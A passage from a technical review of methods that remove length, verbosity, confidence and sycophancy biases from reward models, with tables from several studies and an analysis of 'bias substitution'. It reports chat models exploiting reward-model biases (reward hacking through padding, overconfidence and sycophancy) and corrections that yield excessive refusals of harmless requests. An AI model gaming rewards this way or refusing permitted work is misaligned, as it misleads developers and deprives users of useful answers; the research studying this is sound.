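BIASREDUCER, the method that Liu, Miao and colleagues published in September 2026, also needs names for the biases but doesn't retrain the reward model. It covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Many reward models compute their score as w · h, where h is an internal representation of the prompt and response and w is a list of weights. For each attribute, the method estimates a direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then subtracts some of the weight along that direction:

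w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C.

At λ = 1, the score is no longer linearly correlated with the estimated attribute in the data used for the edit. The researchers choose the λ that changes scores the most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by at most two percentage points. For a new dataset, the method measures how strongly each attribute affects the scores and combines up to four edits, using the responses but not the preference labels.

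The Arena-StyleConflict test contains 1,000 English pairs in which people preferred the shorter response. The longer response is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. The table gives the average accuracy of five reward models on this test and two existing ones.

| Version | Arena-StyleConflict | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBiasBench, superficial features |
|---|---|---|---|
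| Original | 32.8% | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Further training with borrowed responses | 37.6% | 56.8% | 71.6% |
| Edited with BIASREDUCER | 50.8% | 60.8% | 73.9% |

After an 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict, the reward models still score only at chance. The edits seem to have removed a misleading signal without making the models better at predicting what people prefer. The test also can't distinguish a reward model that ignores length from one that has started to penalize it, because a model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. The accuracy limit on ordinary pairs guards against a large overcorrection, but a companion test of pairs in which people preferred the longer response would measure overcorrection directly.

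Training a chat model is a better test of whether the suppressed attributes were exploitable. The researchers trained two small chat models with the original and edited versions of a Mistral reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers.

| Chat model | Reward | Quality, 1 to 10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
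| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Qwen's answers grew by 57 words under the original reward, with little change in quality, but by only 11 words under the edited reward, with a larger improvement. Llama's quality rose equally under both rewards, but the edited one produced shorter and less sycophantic answers. For these attributes, the original reward model was rewarding something that didn't improve the answers. This is good evidence that surface features carried exploitable bias in one reward model. It doesn't show what share of all exploitable bias they carried, because the researchers chose the seven attributes in advance. Since h represents the prompt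 as well as the response, the edit for sycophancy may also affect more than the prompt-free component.

### What each method must know

| Method | What the developer must supply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed responses | The prompt that each response came from | No preference between two irrelevant responses is legitimate |
| Crome | A language model that can identify and edit qualities | The language model's idea of quality is right |
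| DIR | A name for each bias, and a bias label for every pair | The named feature isn't part of quality |
| BIASREDUCER | Seven named attributes with ways to measure them, and sample responses from the new dataset | A single direction captures each attribute well enough |

Mao and colleagues' method, which also improved accuracy and reduced length bias, needs a set of plausible prompts instead. The methods that need the least knowledge of biases make the strongest assumption about prompts. They assume that a preference is a fault if it persists when the prompt is irrelevant.

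How much these methods can help also depends on the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a measurable feature affects a reward model's scores and corrects them after training. This correction improved strongly biased reward models the most and barely changed weakly biased ones. Length affects many newer reward models less, so results from older ones probably overstate what length correction would achieve today.

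### The cost of removing length

Most of the tests above are designed to catch a reward model that relies on style. On ordinary human choices, suppression can make predictions worse. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT and compared two ways of removing the effect of length, ODIN and balancing the training data so that chosen responses were not longer overall than rejected ones. The last row of the table shows their own method.

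| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer response | Errors when people chose the shorter response | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs only by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. They describe the pairs where the longer response won as questions where users want detail, but nobody judged the questions. Any reward model that relies less on length will tend to make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the others. The loss of three to four points in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, because it means length had been helping to predict what people chose.

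Predicting biased labels less well is not necessarily bad, so the effect on a chat model matters more. GPT-4o compared the trained chat models with one trained on the ordinary reward. The balanced version won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, and its answers shrank from 261 tokens to 125, shorter than before reinforcement learning. ODIN nearly tied, winning 28% and losing 31%. GPT-4o may favor longer answers, which would exaggerate these losses, but halving the length of answers still seems likely to remove useful content.

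The egg example suggests why this happens. If a method removed only the one-point bonus for length and layout, the long guide would keep its 1.5 points for suiting a request for a guide, and nothing useful would be lost. But balanced data and ODIN suppress the overall relationship between reward and length. When many users want detail, part of that relationship is in t(x, y), so these methods can remove that part along with the prompt-free bonus.

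Bu and colleagues' alternative keeps a reward for length but lets the prompt set its size:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Here q is a quality score trained to be uncorrelated with length, ℓ is a length score, and g(x) is a weight that the network computes from the prompt. The chat model trained with this reward won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens. This fits the finding from PRISM that people usually favor longer responses, but how much depends on the request. The improvement in accuracy was less robust. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the method scored 63.3%, below the ordinary model's 64.5% but above the 60% to 61% of the two methods that suppress length everywhere.

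### Repairing a preference about the request

Some harmful preferences, such as the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals, need a different remedy because they aren't prompt-free. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%.

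Without the swaps, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below chance, so it had learned to favor unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other subsets, which include math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error of the original model.

The label swaps reverse the preference where the request is harmful. Borrowed responses would not have done this. A refusal and a harmful answer borrowed for a question about eggs would tie, but the original pair would keep the label that rewards compliance. DIR could target refusals if someone specified them as a bias, but making the reward model indifferent to refusals would also be wrong, since a refusal is the right response to some requests and a failure on others.

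This precision depends on human judgment, because the researchers had to inspect the pairs, decide that the voters' choices were undesirable, and override them in favor of a standard of safety. A reward model trained on the swapped pairs could also learn to favor refusals in general, rather than only for harmful requests, which would be a new prompt-free bias. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a good test for this.

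## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

Researchers usually test a debiasing method on the bias it targets. But surface features tend to occur together, so a change in one can bring changes in others. If a chat model can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers, it might do so by sounding more confident. The features in the prompt-free component would then be linked, and the component would be harder to shrink than tests of single features suggest.

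Lamparth and colleagues call this effect bias substitution. In a paper that first appeared in May 2026, they define it formally and look for it in a training experiment.

### Spurious features and how to subtract them

A feature is spurious, by their definition, if it reveals nothing more about quality once you know the prompt and the response's other features. Writing R*(x, y) for true quality and f₁ to f_K for the measured features, fᵢ is spurious if

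average of R*(x, y), given x and all the other features, is the same at every value of fᵢ.

Suppose several guides to boiling eggs match in detail, accuracy and layout, and differ only in padding. If the padded ones are just as good on average, length is spurious. But if detail isn't measured, length becomes informative, because longer guides usually contain more detail. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which features are measured and which responses are compared. Lamparth and colleagues accept that length often won't meet their definition of spurious, and treat a feature as spurious once a developer has chosen to remove it.

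A spurious feature need not be prompt-free. Since fᵢ can depend on the prompt as well as the response, sycophancy can also qualify.

The reward's linear reliance on these features is a set of ordinary regression coefficients, the values g₁ to g_K that minimize the average of

(r(x, y) − g₁f₁ − … − g_K f_K)².

To correct for feature i, a developer subtracts its contribution, which gives r′ = r − gᵢfᵢ. On the responses used for the fit, the weight on feature i becomes zero and the other weights stay the same, so the correction appears to affect only that feature.

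The same subtraction may be wrong for the responses a trained model writes. If reward flattens beyond a certain length, as Zhao and colleagues found, subtracting a slope estimated from short answers would penalize long ones too heavily.

### An example with length and confidence

Even a perfectly linear reward can produce side effects. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves among the starting model's answers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The reward gives a points per unit of length and b points per unit of confidence. By the formula for the best attainable model, training changes the averages to

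length: (a + ρb) / β, confidence: (b + ρa) / β.

Removing the reward for length therefore changes average confidence by −ρa/β. The table uses a = 1, b = 0.5 and β = 1, with a penalty subtracted from a.

| Length penalty | Length if ρ = −0.4 | Confidence if ρ = −0.4 | Confidence if ρ = +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| 1, which cancels the bonus | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.2 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

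If confident answers tend to be short, the bonus for length lowers confidence. Canceling the bonus raises confidence from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the reward for confidence doesn't change. A penalty twice the size needed to cancel the bonus raises confidence to 0.9. If confident answers tend to be long, the same corrections make the model less confident.

Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection, so a length correction that also reduced overconfidence would qualify, although most developers would welcome that result.

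### A length penalty in training

For the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model was the Llama version of Skywork V2, which often scored plain wrong answers above hedged correct ones in the audit by Fein and colleagues. The training reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 600 steps.

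They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which require a written answer. For TriviaQA, the models also stated the probability that each answer was correct.

| | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
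| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty seems to have caused the later shifts. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

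Confidence rose by only four percentage points, while accuracy fell by 15. The gap between them grew from 24 to 43 points, and about four-fifths of that growth came from the fall in accuracy. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

The strongest penalty also overcorrected the length bias. Ordinary training had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and this penalty removed 34. The weaker penalty returned answers to roughly their original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. The clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers shorter than the untrained model's.

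Lamparth and colleagues suggest that chat models hedge at length when they are unsure, so a length penalty removes hedges, which reward models already score lower. That could explain the higher confidence, but removing a hedge doesn't make a correct answer wrong. The penalty may have damaged written answers in some other way that wouldn't show up on MMLU, which requires only a single-letter answer. The researchers didn't check whether the models refused more questions or measure the quality of answers to ordinary requests.

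Sycophancy, measured by how often models abandoned correct answers, did not change significantly. The measurable shift in this experiment was from one visible feature of the response to another. The untrained model already abandoned correct answers 65% of the time, which may have left little room for an increase.

The side effect may differ between setups. In an earlier study described by Lamparth and colleagues, Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other chat models, using a different reward model. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive caution and refusal, almost the opposite of overconfidence. The study gave examples of the refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

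### Why a fixed test set can't settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true quality of every response.

The proof uses the same reward model, correction and test set for four starting models. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, but their correlations in the starting models' own answers differ from one model to another. The table shows the effect of the correction after training with β = 1.

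| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test scores are the same in all four cases because the test doesn't use the starting model. In the third row, confidence falls, so "substitution" is an odd name for that case. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the proof would still hold.

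Fixed tests can still be useful predictors, although the theorem rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that the test responses come from a different source than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a developer who knows β can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, but the estimate is unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes.

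The remedy is to compare chat models trained with and without the correction, measuring both quality and the untargeted features. This is sufficient almost by definition, since changes in quality and untargeted features define the four results in the table. However, quality is hard to measure, and a test that finds no problem covers only the features the developer chose to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models.

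They also recommend reporting how widely the scores vary before and after the correction. Doubling every score changes no ranking, but it affects training in the same way as halving β. A side effect could therefore come from a change in scale rather than from removing a particular feature.

### Two length corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, a calibration, fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds an internal direction that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, then removes it. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

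On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts. It also gives how often the corrected model's selections beat the original model's on a length-adjusted comparison.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
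|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama) | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 8 billion) | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 0.6 billion) | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers within prompts, and the average strength of the relationship between length and score rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall correlation mixes this relationship with differences between prompts, such as higher scores for all answers to prompts that call for long answers. Those differences belong to c(x) and don't affect selection. A curve that removes them along with the bias can easily subtract too much or too little.

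The overall correlation can also mislead in the other direction. In one test by Fein and colleagues, the overall rank correlation between reward and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after their correction.

On school math problems, calibration left all five models favoring longer answers within prompts, and lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Most of the other changes in accuracy and win rate were small. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure other features here, so these failures could come from overcorrecting for length, without any other bias growing stronger. The experiment is better evidence that a correction can appear to work on one measure of length bias but fail on the one that affects which answer is selected.

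### Length and sycophancy in chat models' answers

In the two-feature example, a side effect can occur only if the two features are correlated in the chat model's own answers. To look for a correlation between length and sycophancy, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Another language model had labeled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behavior.

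Answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for the model and the post. This may be because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. If the correlation carries over to training, a length penalty could increase this kind of sycophancy. The training experiment found no increase in sycophancy, but it only measured whether models abandon correct answers.

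The result also depends on how one measures sycophancy. When the same models separately gave a one-word verdict on each post, the verdicts had no reliable relationship with the length of the longer answers. The two measures agreed only 72% of the time.

Whether an answer endorses the poster depends on what the poster did, so this correlation links a feature of the response to a relation between the prompt and the response. The features that change together may therefore not match the prompt-free component, and a correction aimed at that component could also change prompt-related biases.

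### What earlier studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. They sort the papers by what happened to answer quality after training or selection:

- **Five** had at least one setting in which quality fell. For two of these, the evidence comes from the retests above.
- **Twelve** reported better quality but didn't track a sufficient set of untargeted features.
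- **Thirteen** didn't isolate the effect of the correction on quality, or didn't measure it.

None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting chat models sound, though some reported a few other features. With Crome, for example, the responses chosen by best-of-N selection refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the ordinary reward model.

The failures in the first group don't establish substitution either. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in WebGPT, their reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Balancing may have removed useful information about quality without strengthening another bias. The review shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but not how often it happened.

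### Correcting several features at once

One way to handle connected biases is to correct them together. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changes the weights of training pairs to meet three or fifteen targets at once, then retrains the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues report that, as a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, in the version of the test where style favors the right answer. Length and refusal were connected in the training data. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new reward model leaned towards short refusals.

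*RewardExplainer* used the six mechanisms it discovered to create training data for three reward models. All three improved on two bias benchmarks and largely kept their general accuracy. But these tests use fixed responses, so they have the limitation that the impossibility theorem describes.

Gaebler and colleagues, whose reward is a weighted sum of scores on written criteria, tried constraining every weight at once so that desirable behaviors could only raise the reward and undesirable ones could only lower it. The results were similar to those of their main analysis, in which a penalty on sycophancy made chat models less sensitive to users' opinions. Such constraints stop the reward from directly favoring any listed fault, but a fault can still spread if it is correlated with something the reward favors, and the constraints don't protect against faults missing from the list.

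*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that correcting one anticipated feature does "not change the shape of the proxy". Its method replaces the single score with comparisons along several dimensions and limits how far training can drift along any one of them. Lamparth and colleagues note that the method outperformed ordinary GRPO on four benchmarks, but that length was the only untargeted feature the paper reported. The GRPO model was also past its best point in training when the two were compared.

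Liu and colleagues used BIASREDUCER to reduce both verbosity and sycophancy in chat models, which is the best evidence that a joint correction can still work in training. The edit targeted both biases, so the result shows that several biases can shrink together, but not whether others grew.

### Do the features share a source?

If reducing one feature increases another, the two are coupled, but they don't necessarily come from a single underlying preference. In the length-penalty experiment, the reward model was frozen, so its preference for confidence was the same at every penalty. The coupling must have come from how the chat model's behavior changed, and correlations between features in the chat model's writing would be enough to produce it.

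Retraining a reward model can also couple features. If length stops predicting the labels, the model may rely more on formatting, which predicts some of the same choices. Lamparth and colleagues cite a precedent in image recognition, where training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another. This can happen even if the two cues are entirely separate, as long as both help to predict the label.

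A study by Beigi and colleagues, summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, offers some evidence that the biases have a common source. Answers that exploited a reward model through length had nearly identical internal representations to those that exploited it through sycophancy. A detector trained on one kind also detected the other, and a chat model trained to exploit one bias also showed more of the other. Sycophancy went with longer answers in this study but shorter ones in the Reddit data, so the direction of the relationship varies.

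If the preferences for length and confidence come from one underlying taste, weakening that taste in the preference data should reduce the reward for both. If length and confidence are instead separate cues that each partly explain the same labels, removing the length cue should increase the reward for confidence. A developer could test which explanation is right by retraining on length-balanced data, then scoring counterfactual pairs that differ in confidence but not length.
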